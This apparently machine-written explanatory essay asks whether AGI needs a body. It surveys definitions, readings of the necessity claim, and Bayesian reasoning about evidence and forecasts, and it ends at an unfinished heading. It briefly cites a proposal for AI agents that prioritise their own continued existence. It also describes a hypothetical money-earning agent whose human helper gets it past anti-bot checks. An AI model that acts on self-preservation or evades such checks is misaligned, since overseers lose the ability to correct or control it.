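# What would show whether artificial general intelligence needs a body

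## The claim that general intelligence needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it needs a body, and recent progress has intensified the disagreement. In 2026, AI software that controls no body proved famous conjectures in mathematics, while the best home robots still fail at many ordinary chores. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, Tobi Delbruck, an engineer at ETH Zurich, asks why the most capable robot a household can buy, decades after the first robots, is a rather dumb vacuum cleaner puck. The paper grew out of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers.

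People who think bodies are optional believe a machine can think without one, and that building it good hands is a separate robotics problem. Others suspect that software without a body lacks something every toddler has, and that proving theorems can't make up for it. The strong version of this suspicion is the necessity claim, which holds that no system can be an AGI without embodiment.

The debate over whether intelligence needs a body is older than today's AI. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, trace one side back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1976 described intelligence as the processing of symbols on any kind of hardware. They put the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the other side, because he argued in 1991 that intelligence needs only perception and action. In 1990, Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of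 how a system's symbols can mean anything if the system can explain each one only by pointing to other symbols.

### What counts as a body

Embodiment is having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them. Humanoid robots have physical bodies, and Google DeepMind is now putting its Gemini model in them, according to Rogers (2026) in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain that can jump between robot bodies*. Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her collaborators are building a computer model of a fruit fly in which simulated nerves, wired according to maps of the real insect's nervous system, drive a simulated body in a physics engine. This fly exists only in a computer, but it is embodied because its nerves send commands to its legs and get feedback from them.

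Other writers define embodiment differently. Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for presence in the physical world, which would exclude the simulated fly. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) counts virtual avatars and wearable devices but not agents that exist only on the web and have no visual form. *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), by Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, has the widest definition, covering anything that perceives its environment, interacts with it, learns from it and adapts. Their example is a router that learns to manage traffic in a telecommunications network. A generally intelligent AI agent that browsed the web and learned as it went would be a counterexample to the necessity claim under Ma and Narayanan's definition, but it could count as embodied under Paolo and colleagues' definition.

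Grounding is a link between a system's symbols and what they stand for. A child links the word "ripe" to bananas by eating them. A model trained on captioned photographs has a more limited link, to yellow skin and brown spots. Software that has just read about bananas links the word only to other words, and researchers dispute whether that is grounding at all. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, point out that any account of ripeness ultimately depends on someone having safely eaten a banana of that shade. However, a system can have grounding without a body. When a software agent writes a program, runs it and observes a crash, it connects the word "error" to something outside the text.

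A disembodied system is an AI that controls no body. A chatbot is one, and so is a coding agent, even if it searches the web and runs programs. Two other terms describe what a model learned from. A text-only model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, is a language model that learned only from text. A multimodal model, such as Gemini, learned from text together with images, sound or video. These terms need to be kept separate from "disembodied" because the same model can be used with or without a body. Gemini is a disembodied system in a phone app and part of an embodied one in a humanoid robot.

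### Three readings of the claim

People who agree that "AGI needs a body" can mean different things by it, and an observation that refutes one version of the claim may not refute another.

On the learning reading, a system must learn through a body to become generally intelligent. At some stage it must have pushed, dropped and bumped into things, and no amount of text or video can replace that experience. Tan and Jaiswal argue for a version of this. They accept that software has reached human level at single intellectual abilities without a body, but deny that general intelligence can emerge the same way, so even many brilliant proofs would not count against their view. One system would refute the learning reading if it matched people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including everyday reasoning about physical things, with no robot or simulated body anywhere in its training.

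On the thinking reading, a system must have a body while it thinks. Paolo and colleagues lean this way when they call for agents that stay bound to the real world, keep learning from it and prioritize their own continued existence. This reading is unusually easy to test in software, because engineers can copy what a model has learned out of a robot and run it on a server. If a robot became an AGI and its copy on the server still matched people on every cognitive task, the thinking reading would be false, however much the body had contributed earlier. Gemini already runs both with and without a body, but it began without one, so it provides little evidence about what a mind loses when it loses its body.

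The physical-work reading holds that a system is not general unless it can do physical work. No feat of reasoning can refute this, but a clear case of general intelligence that does no physical work can. Four academics at the University of California San Diego offer the physicist Stephen Hawking as such a case. As Johnson recounts in the university's summary of their argument, Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The example is a good one against the physical-work reading, but it does not count against the learning reading, since Hawking grew up with an able body and fell ill only as a young man. A defender of the physical-work reading can also reply that the term AGI exists to mark the arrival of machines that can take over human labour, so Hawking's mind is beside the point. The two sides are then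 arguing about which of the many definitions of AGI to use.

### Which definitions of AGI include physical tasks

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of that work is physical, such as building, farming, nursing and driving. Whether a system without a body could outperform people at "most" valuable work depends on how one counts and prices jobs, and the charter gives no rule for that. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) noticed the ambiguity in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They doubted that OpenAI meant to include robots, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant, since the definition was written three years earlier. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles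 that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI before proposing their own. Most of the nine concern non-physical tasks. An exception is a set of five tests from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. That test is a variant of the "coffee test" proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and a machine would need a robot body to pass it. Morris and colleagues rank systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent AGI", the level they think closest to what most people have meant by the term, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In their view, physical skill makes a system more general but is not a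 precondition for AGI, so they reject the physical-work reading. They leave the learning reading open, because a system may need experience in the physical world to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks demand.

Newer definitions have not converged. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth ten per cent, and leaves out motor skills and touch because the aim is to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. In October 2025 GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. It lost no points for lacking a body, and its lowest result was a zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition does require senses, however. Two of the ten abilities are seeing and hearing, so a text-only model could score at most 80 per cent.

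Google DeepMind's later framework is less clear on whether general intelligence needs a body. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties and propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on each. One faculty, "generation", covers everything a system puts out, including writing, speech, computer control and control of a body or robotic actuators. Burnell and colleagues add that a system that lags people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Taken strictly, that would make physical control a requirement. But they leave open how to combine the separate tasks into a score for each faculty, and with a simple average, a system that writes and speaks very well might meet the standard for "generation" without being able to control a body.

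A few writers want the definition of AGI to include physical tasks. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, set aside the general argument and define a separate target, "Embodied AGI", as a system that does diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people do. They placed the systems of May 2025 between levels one and two on their five-level scale. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for defining AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, arguing that a definition that seems to leave out walking is not general. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that including or excluding physical tasks is a value-laden choice, because it depends on a judgement about which tasks matter. No experiment can settle that judgement, but experiments can test the learning and thinking readings,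 which make predictions that could fail once the list of tasks is fixed.

### Who holds the claim and who rejects it

The most prominent recent statement in favour is in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (January 2026), where Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for creating generally intelligent agents. They base this largely on the observation that every agent people agree to call intelligent has a body. They also allow that language models may already show a "simulated" general intelligence, as distinct from the "actual" kind. The individual statements printed with the report vary in strength. Brunton calls it reasonable to suppose that embodied systems "may be a necessary path". Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, thinks the term AGI now covers two separate goals: software that does most economically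 valuable work, and a human-like mind that learns continually from its own experience. He lists "some form of embodiment" among the requirements only for the human-like mind.

Tan and Jaiswal go further than the workshop did. They hold that AGI cannot emerge without a body, and they also predict that most discerning researchers would stay unconvinced by any candidate until it had successfully controlled a robot for an extended period in live, uncontrolled situations. These claims are separate, because a system could be an AGI and fail to convince anyone. Opinion polls could check the prediction about researchers. Paolo and colleagues call embodied AI the necessary next step towards AGI, but they define it broadly enough to include routers, so their claim is weaker than it sounds.

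Several claims about AI and embodiment are weaker than the claim that general intelligence needs a body. Roboticists at Brown University argue in the university's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) that language models are not truly intelligent and that conversation through text is not a sufficient test of intelligence. One can accept both points and still think a better disembodied system would pass a better test. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that a team of neuroscientists led from the University of Southern California wants AI to have a sense of embodiment to improve its reasoning and safety. China is backing embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI, according to *China’s Embodied AI*, a study from CSET at Georgetown University, but a government can fund one path without believing it is the only one.

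Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence requires grounding but deny that grounding requires a body. They define intelligence by four properties (motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience) and argue that a digital agent could have all of them. They imagine a language agent on a server that must earn a certain sum of money in a fixed time. It finds websites where it can sell code fixes, builds small software tools to sell, compares the returns and shifts its effort to what pays. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets it past checks designed to block bots, but contributes no ideas. The helper does, however, give the agent a legal identity and physical help. Ma and Narayanan also expect AI to arise first from embodiment, for practical reasons, and they allow that a feel for physical things may require a body, but they deny that intelligence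 includes such a feel. Much of their dispute with Tan and Jaiswal is over this last point. Tan and Jaiswal think intelligence does include it, since even an abstract plan has to be feasible in the real world.

The San Diego group of Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) goes furthest in denying the claim. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, they argue that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, general intelligence does not need a body. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. His objection is not about bodies, and someone who accepts it need not believe that future systems will require them.

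Some of the more careful writing takes neither side. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds converging support for the idea that human concepts rest on bodily experience, but judges that the evidence does not establish that general intelligence needs a body. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly holds that understanding human intelligence requires attention to the human body, but that the general notion of intelligence should allow for minds with other bodies or none.

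### Why the answer changes the date

If general intelligence needs a body, faster chips, more text and better training would keep improving disembodied systems without ever making them generally intelligent. Forecasts of AGI that extrapolate from their progress would therefore be too early. How soon AGI arrived would depend on progress in robots, or in simulations good enough to replace them.

That pace is slower at present. Speakers at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing put embodied AI at least five years behind language models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026). One of them, the head of a chip company, called the shortage of data from the physical world the greatest obstacle. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, is more pessimistic and expects the present generation of humanoids to fail at skilled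 handwork despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or more, being spent on their training. Kanan's forecast depends on the target. In the near term he expects software that lets anyone command the equivalent of a large virtual workforce, but he expects the first genuinely human-like systems only by the mid-2030s.

The length of the delay also depends on which reading is true. If general intelligence needs a body only for learning, one successful training effort would be enough, perhaps largely in simulation, and its makers could then copy the result onto any number of servers. Under the physical-work reading, AGI would have to wait for machines that can cook and lay pipes. Under the thinking reading, every running copy would need its own body even after the first success, so the number of AGIs could grow only as fast as factories built robots or computers simulated them.

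## How an observation can count for or against the claim

The necessity claim is a universal statement, since it covers every system that anyone could ever build. The philosopher of science Karl Popper pointed out that no number of agreeing cases can prove such a statement, because the next case might contradict it, but a single genuine counterexample refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine. The necessity claim similarly amounts to saying that there is no AGI without a body, so one such AGI would refute it. Refuting the learning reading would take an AGI without a body whose training history also involved no body.

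An AGI with a body would prove much less than one without. A humanoid robot that matched people at everything would show that a system with a body can be generally intelligent, but not whether software could have done the same without one. More such robots wouldn't help. Fellous and colleagues point out that all the agreed cases of intelligence have bodies, but this doesn't settle the question either, because until recently every candidate was an animal, and animals have bodies whether or not intelligence needs them. Failures of disembodied systems are better evidence, because the claim that AGI needs a body implies that such systems will always fall short somewhere. These failures can support the claim but never prove it, since the next system might succeed.

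Even a decisive counterexample can refute the claim only if people accept it. Popper allowed that an apparent counterexample may come from a measurement error or a biased observer. He compared accepting one to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreement and may later overturn. Researchers already disagree about what counts as AGI, since Chen and colleagues include current language models and Marcus does not. While that dispute lasts, most of the usable evidence comes from achievements that fall short of AGI, which can make the claim more or less probable without refuting it.

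### How far one result should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of one means that the observation is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's belief in the claim. The further the ratio is from one, in either direction, the more the observation should change that belief.

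Suppose a researcher thinks the necessity claim has a 40 per cent chance of being true. She and her colleagues agree on a test of everyday physical reasoning, with questions such as whether a stack of plates will topple. They ask whether a system trained without a robot or simulated body will match the median adult on the test by the end of 2028. She gives the system a 30 per cent chance if the claim is true, because software might master one test without being generally intelligent, and a 90 per cent chance if the claim is false, because the system might still miss the deadline.

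In 100 imagined cases that match her beliefs, the claim is true in 40 and false in 60. The system passes in 12 of the 40 and 54 of the 60, so the claim is true in only 12 of the 66 passes. A pass should therefore lower her belief to 18 per cent. The system fails in the other 34 cases, and the claim is true in 28 of them, so a failure should raise her belief to 82 per cent.

Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same answers with less work. The researcher starts with odds of 2 to 3 on the claim. A pass has a ratio of 0.3 divided by 0.9, or one third, which changes the odds to 2 to 9. A failure has a ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.1, or seven, which changes them to 14 to 3. Failure is the stronger evidence here because she gave the system a 0.9 probability of passing if bodies were unnecessary.

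People who start far apart will still be far apart after one result. With the same likelihoods, a pass lowers a believer's confidence only from 95 per cent to 86 per cent, while a sceptic's falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Five independent passes of that strength would bring the believer down to 7 per cent. However, five tests that one model passes in the same month are hardly independent, because whatever helped it pass the first probably helped it pass the others.

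The likelihood ratio leaves out how likely the event is to happen. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores forecasting questions by their "value of information", the average drop in uncertainty that the answer brings. It measures uncertainty in bits, and a fifty-fifty question has one bit. The researcher's 40 per cent probability has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and the reasoning test would remove 0.29 of them on average.

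A far more dramatic event would be everyone agreeing by the end of 2028 that some disembodied system is an AGI. That would refute the claim outright. But if this has only a 10 per cent chance of happening even when the claim is false, it will probably not happen, and its absence would raise her belief only from 40 to 43 per cent. Learning whether it happened would therefore give her about 0.05 bits of information on average, a sixth of what she would get from the modest reasoning test.

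Questions of this kind take some effort to find. For *Conditional trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters about what would change their minds on the risks of AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answers to these questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the average question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

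### Success and failure cannot both be support

Before the test, the researcher expects a pass with 66 per cent probability, which would take her to 18 per cent, and a failure with 34 per cent probability, which would take her to 82. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, comes to 40 per cent, exactly where she started. This holds for any choice of numbers:

P(claim) = P(claim, given a pass) × P(pass) + P(claim, given a failure) × P(failure)

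If one outcome of a test would raise confidence in a claim, the other outcome has to lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrated it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, which broke it. Accusers treated a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they treated calm as proof too, because witches were supposed to feign innocence.

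Someone might take a chatbot's mistake about spilled water as a sign that it needs a body, and its correct answer a year later as a sign that it only imitates people who have bodies. Each reading may sound reasonable alone, but the mistake and the correct answer can't both count as support for the claim that general intelligence needs a body.

Tan and Jaiswal's refusal to count single intellectual feats against the need for a body is consistent, but it must also apply to the absence of such feats. If great AI mathematics is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, then the long years when AI could not do such mathematics were never evidence for the claim. Likewise, opponents who treat each new proof as evidence against the claim have to accept that a long period without proofs would have supported it.

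### From belief in the claim to the date of AGI

To turn the researcher's beliefs into a forecast, suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 20 per cent chance if it needs a body and a 70 per cent chance if it does not (these numbers are also invented). Her overall chance is 0.4 × 20 plus 0.6 × 70, or 50 per cent. If the software passes the reasoning test, her belief in the claim drops to 18 per cent and her overall chance of AGI by 2035 rises to 61 per cent. If the software fails, that overall chance falls to 29 per cent.

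Each ten-point rise in her belief in the claim lowers her forecast by five points, so nothing she learns about the claim alone can push the forecast below 20 or above 70 per cent. The calculation also assumes that she learns nothing else from the test. In practice, a missed deadline would probably make her doubt the 70 per cent too, because it would suggest that software is improving more slowly than she thought. If she cut that figure to 50, her forecast after a failure would be 25 per cent.

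Her forecast can also change while her belief in the claim stays the same. If robots began to do chores reliably in homes they had never entered before, she would keep her probability that AGI needs a body at 40 per cent, because good robots are about as likely whether or not it does. But a body would now be less of an obstacle, so she might raise the chance of AGI by 2035, if it needs one, from 20 to 50 per cent. Her overall forecast would then be 0.4 × 50 plus 0.6 × 70, or 62 per cent, a change as large as the software's pass would have produced.

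| What the researcher learns | Belief that AGI needs a body | Chance of AGI by 2035 if it does | Overall chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Software passes the reasoning test | 18% | 20% | 61% |
| Software fails the reasoning test | 82% | 20% | 29% |
| Robots cope with unfamiliar homes | 40% | 50% | 62% |
| Software passes and robots cope | 18% | 50% | 66% |
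| Software fails and robots cope | 82% | 50% | 54% |

News about robots matters most to people who believe the claim. It raises the forecast by about 25 points if the software has failed the test, but by only about 5 if the software has passed.

The rule about averages also applies to robots. The researcher may already have thought there was a one in four chance that robots would get this far. Her 20 per cent would then have taken that chance into account, so if the robots fall short she has to lower it, here to 10 per cent. Her overall forecast would fall to 46 per cent.

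Two people can give the same date for different reasons. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that a forecaster can disagree with someone else's model over how likely an event is, or over how the event would affect the final answer. A second forecaster might also arrive at 50 per cent for 2035, but think it 80 per cent likely that AGI needs a body and expect good robots soon. He would put the chance of AGI at 40 per cent if it needs a body and 90 per cent if it does not. A breakthrough that added 30 points to the chance of AGI if it needs a body would raise his total by 24 points and the researcher's by 12.

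Real forecasts include dates both earlier and later than the invented one. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, put the first general AI system in November 2030. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed that spring gave a median of 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). The panel's definition requires AGI to surpass the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Because that definition excludes physical tasks, needing a body for physical work cannot delay the date, but needing one to learn or think still could.

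### Other explanations for a failure

Software that fails the reasoning test may have failed because it had too little data or computing power, or because its makers chose a poor training method, rather than because it lacks a body. The same problem arises throughout science. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because deriving a prediction from it requires further assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary. If the prediction fails, the scientist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge.

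The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases in which a planet strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. When Uranus did, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan near the sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit.

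In the researcher's example, the 90 per cent figure depends on auxiliary assumptions. By giving the software only a 10 per cent chance of failing if bodies are unnecessary, she assumed that its data, computing power and training method would almost certainly be good enough. If she had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that these would be inadequate, a failure would have raised her belief in the claim to 54 per cent instead of 82. A plateau in AI progress as a whole is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a shortage of fresh data could also cause one.

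Interpreting a pass also requires assumptions, because the software may pass if the questions leaked into its training data or if the test allows shortcuts. If the researcher thought these problems gave the software a 60 per cent chance of passing even if the claim were true, a pass would lower her belief in the claim only to 31 per cent.

On her numbers, 82 per cent of the blame for a failure falls on the missing body and 18 per cent on everything else, and different numbers would give a different split. Michael Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard way of sharing out blame by probability begs the question against people who think the problem of dividing blame has no solution, and he proposed another method. A more practical safeguard is to ask whether anyone can check an excuse separately. Popper called an assumption ad hoc if someone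 introduced it to explain one difficulty and nobody could test it independently. Gershman (2019) notes that people use auxiliary hypotheses to shield their beliefs, but the Neptune case shows that such hypotheses can also lead to discoveries.

"Too little data" can be a reasonable explanation for the failure of a system without a body if whoever offers it says how much more would be enough, because the next model will then show whether they were right. "The wrong method" is much harder to check, since there is always another method to try. Defenders of the necessity claim can similarly explain away a success by saying that the system relied on the bodily experience of the people who wrote its training text. Once they allow that, it is hard to see what could count against their claim.

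The claim's own predictions are also weaker than they may sound. The claim is about general intelligence, not directly about a quiz on toppling plates. Joint tests of rival theories of consciousness have met a similar difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* says that when an experiment does not directly target a theory, the theory's supporters may need auxiliary hypotheses to predict anything, and then have low confidence in the prediction. So it would be wrong to assume that, if the claim is true, the software has almost no chance of passing.

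### Why the prediction has to come first

Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Once a result is known, it is easy to find auxiliary assumptions that fit it. Philosophers disagree about whether the timing matters in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. John Maynard Keynes thought that hypotheses proposed before the data look stronger only because people usually have some independent reason for proposing them, and that a lucky guess gets no extra support from being made early.

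Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites them back and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people trust the second person's hundredth prediction far more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Both views give a reason to write down forecasts about embodiment early. On Keynes's view, the record shows what reasons people had before they knew the answer, and on Maher's it shows whose method works.

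A prediction also needs a deadline. "Software will master physical reasoning one day" can come true but can never be shown false, because success could always come later. In the researcher's example, the software's failure raised her belief in the claim to 82 per cent only because the prediction had a deadline. Without one, the test could only have weakened the claim.

The terms also need to be defined. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made "AGI 2027" one of its nine predictions in October 2026 without defining AGI, and Lee asks how anyone will grade it. The report's other forecasting practices are good. Benaich grades each year's predictions himself, against all their conditions. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

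*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how a more careful forecast fared when checked. The forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would still be unable to play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. It ruled out special fine-tuning and allowed only generic supporting software. By August it seemed to have failed, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had finished one Pokémon game in May, after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable had finished another in June, in about 50 hours. That verdict still required judgement, because nobody had specified how long a typical ten-year-old needs.

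Dated forecasts also show which errors people tend to make. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that the general public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had all expected slower progress than occurred. In a test of the necessity claim, people who habitually underrate software will set its chance of passing too low, even assuming the claim is true, and so will treat a pass as stronger evidence against the claim than it is.

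Researchers who agree on a test in advance may still not change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run studies jointly with their intellectual opponents whether either side's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some in the last group said the work had shown when each side's intuition holds.

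## Theoretical arguments and the predictions they make

Most people who hold that general intelligence needs a body reached that view by argument, some of them decades before anyone could test it on a machine. Those early predictions are useful because nobody could have tailored them to what language models turned out to do.

### A dictionary that leads only to more words

Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerns systems that manipulate symbols using rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as standing for horses or prices, but the machine has no access to that interpretation. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad considers someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. An adult who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and a lifetime of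 experience. A learner with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next and never find out what anything meant. Harnad thinks a machine with only symbols is like that learner.

In Harnad's remedy, the learner stores sensory copies of what horses look like, works out which features separate them from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once she has done the same for "stripes", someone can tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she will recognise the first one she sees. Few words need this direct link to the senses. According to his blog post *Vector Grounding?*, around 1,000 are enough for definitions alone to supply the rest of the dictionary.

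The argument is about meaning, but its supporters also drew predictions about behaviour from it. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, unless it had experienced the world as people do. Otherwise, he argued, well-chosen questions would reveal that it lacked associations people form through experience. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, thought that a computer on its own, however rich its database, was unlikely even to perform well in exchanges that draw heavily on sensory and practical experience.

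Harnad's prediction has fared badly. Language models now talk fluently about the feel of wet sand, and Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which such models passed a Turing test. French can reply that the judges did not ask the probing questions he had in mind, but the models met Harnad's lower standard. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that nobody can honestly claim to be unsurprised by what ChatGPT can do. He suspects that regularities in language, visible only in enormous quantities of text, make up for some of the experience the models lack.

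Harnad still denies that ChatGPT understands anything. The test he would accept requires a robot whose speech and actions nobody could tell from a person's over a lifetime. A system without a body fails this test automatically, so its failure doesn't show how well it thinks.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) is the most developed reply on behalf of neural networks. They argue that a system's internal states must refer to things in the world, and that some language models, especially those refined with human feedback, have the right causal history for this. On their account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such reference. Harnad answers that the numbers inside a network are just more symbols, and that a language model can't recognise or handle an apple.

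Half of that answer no longer applies to multimodal models, which can recognise an apple in a photograph. The remedy Harnad sketched in 1990, a neural network that learns to match names to sensory images, is close to training a model on captioned pictures. He would add that the system must also be able to handle the apple, but he concedes in the blog post that it is unclear how many senses and what kind of body grounding requires. His argument therefore supports giving AI senses much more strongly than it supports giving it a body.

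### Every known example has a body

Fellous and colleagues observe that every agreed case of intelligence has a body. They add that if intelligence means adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, many animals have it. They also argue that there is an evolutionary continuity from the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to that of people. Their argument depends heavily on the definition, because only organisms survive and reproduce in this sense, and every organism has a body.

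The agreed examples of general intelligence all have bodies, but they also descend from the same early life, so their shared features are a poor guide to what intelligence requires. They share cells, DNA and a need for food too, and if every common feature were a requirement, a general intelligence would also have to eat. Octopuses and chimpanzees evolved their intelligence separately, on lines that split more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that quite different nervous systems can support it. But both are still animals, so the comparison doesn't show whether a body is necessary. Similarly, everything that could take off, steer and land under its own power in 1800 flapped its wings, but aeroplanes don't need to.

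The fact that all known intelligent animals have bodies is almost no evidence that general intelligence needs one, since naturally evolved minds would almost certainly have bodies either way. *What General Intelligence Requires* accepts that the field has only one example to work from, human intelligence, and proposes that a feature counts as a requirement only if a system without it could not acquire skills across some substantial class of domains. Applying this test to bodies requires evidence about which skills a disembodied system cannot acquire, and examples of animals with bodies don't provide it.

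Ma and Narayanan explain the pattern differently. In their view, survival is just a very difficult, long-running goal in a detailed, changing and responsive world, and organisms became intelligent because achieving it required intelligence. They argue that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also produce intelligence.

### Four years of seeing against all the text online

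Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, makes a more quantitative argument. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) ("Yann LeCun: training on text alone will never bring AI to human-level intelligence") reported his latest version on 30 November. A language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain.

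Text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that a language model's training text and the visual data a child takes in by age four each come to about 100 terabytes. Before rounding, the child's total is 1.3 to 1.9 times larger, though it covers only four years and one sense. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and that systems must learn to understand the real world.

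The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. If bytes measured how much a learner could know, the model and the child should be roughly level, but their abilities differ widely. The child can't prove theorems as the model can, and the model has no experience of physical tasks the child can do, such as pouring a drink.

Bytes from the eye also differ greatly from bytes of text. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats what she saw in the second before. If only one per cent of the visual stream were new, she would have seen a little over one terabyte of new data, and the text would be 50 to 80 times larger. Text is repetitive too, so that estimate is no more reliable than LeCun's. The result of the comparison depends on how much of each stream the learner can use. The repetition may also be useful, since watching the same cup fall a hundred times is a good way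 to learn about falling. People born blind receive almost no visual data, yet they grow up generally intelligent.

What remains of the argument is the claim that text records only a narrow, abstract part of what people know and leaves out most of their intuitive understanding of physics, cause and space. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more precise prediction from this. It argues that words cannot fully replace simulations of physical interaction, so language models should succeed at complex abstract reasoning but fail at simpler tasks that need physical or spatial grounding. The paper offers this to explain a pattern researchers had already seen, so the prediction would add much support only if it held for future models.

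Even if LeCun is right about text, his arithmetic doesn't show that a body is needed, because the bytes he counts arrive through the eyes and the child could receive them while sitting still. His own remedy fits this. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), his new company, AMI, is building world models, AI meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. If a model became an AGI by learning from video, with no robot or simulated body, LeCun would be right about text, but the learning reading of the necessity claim would be false.

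### The leap that Einstein made

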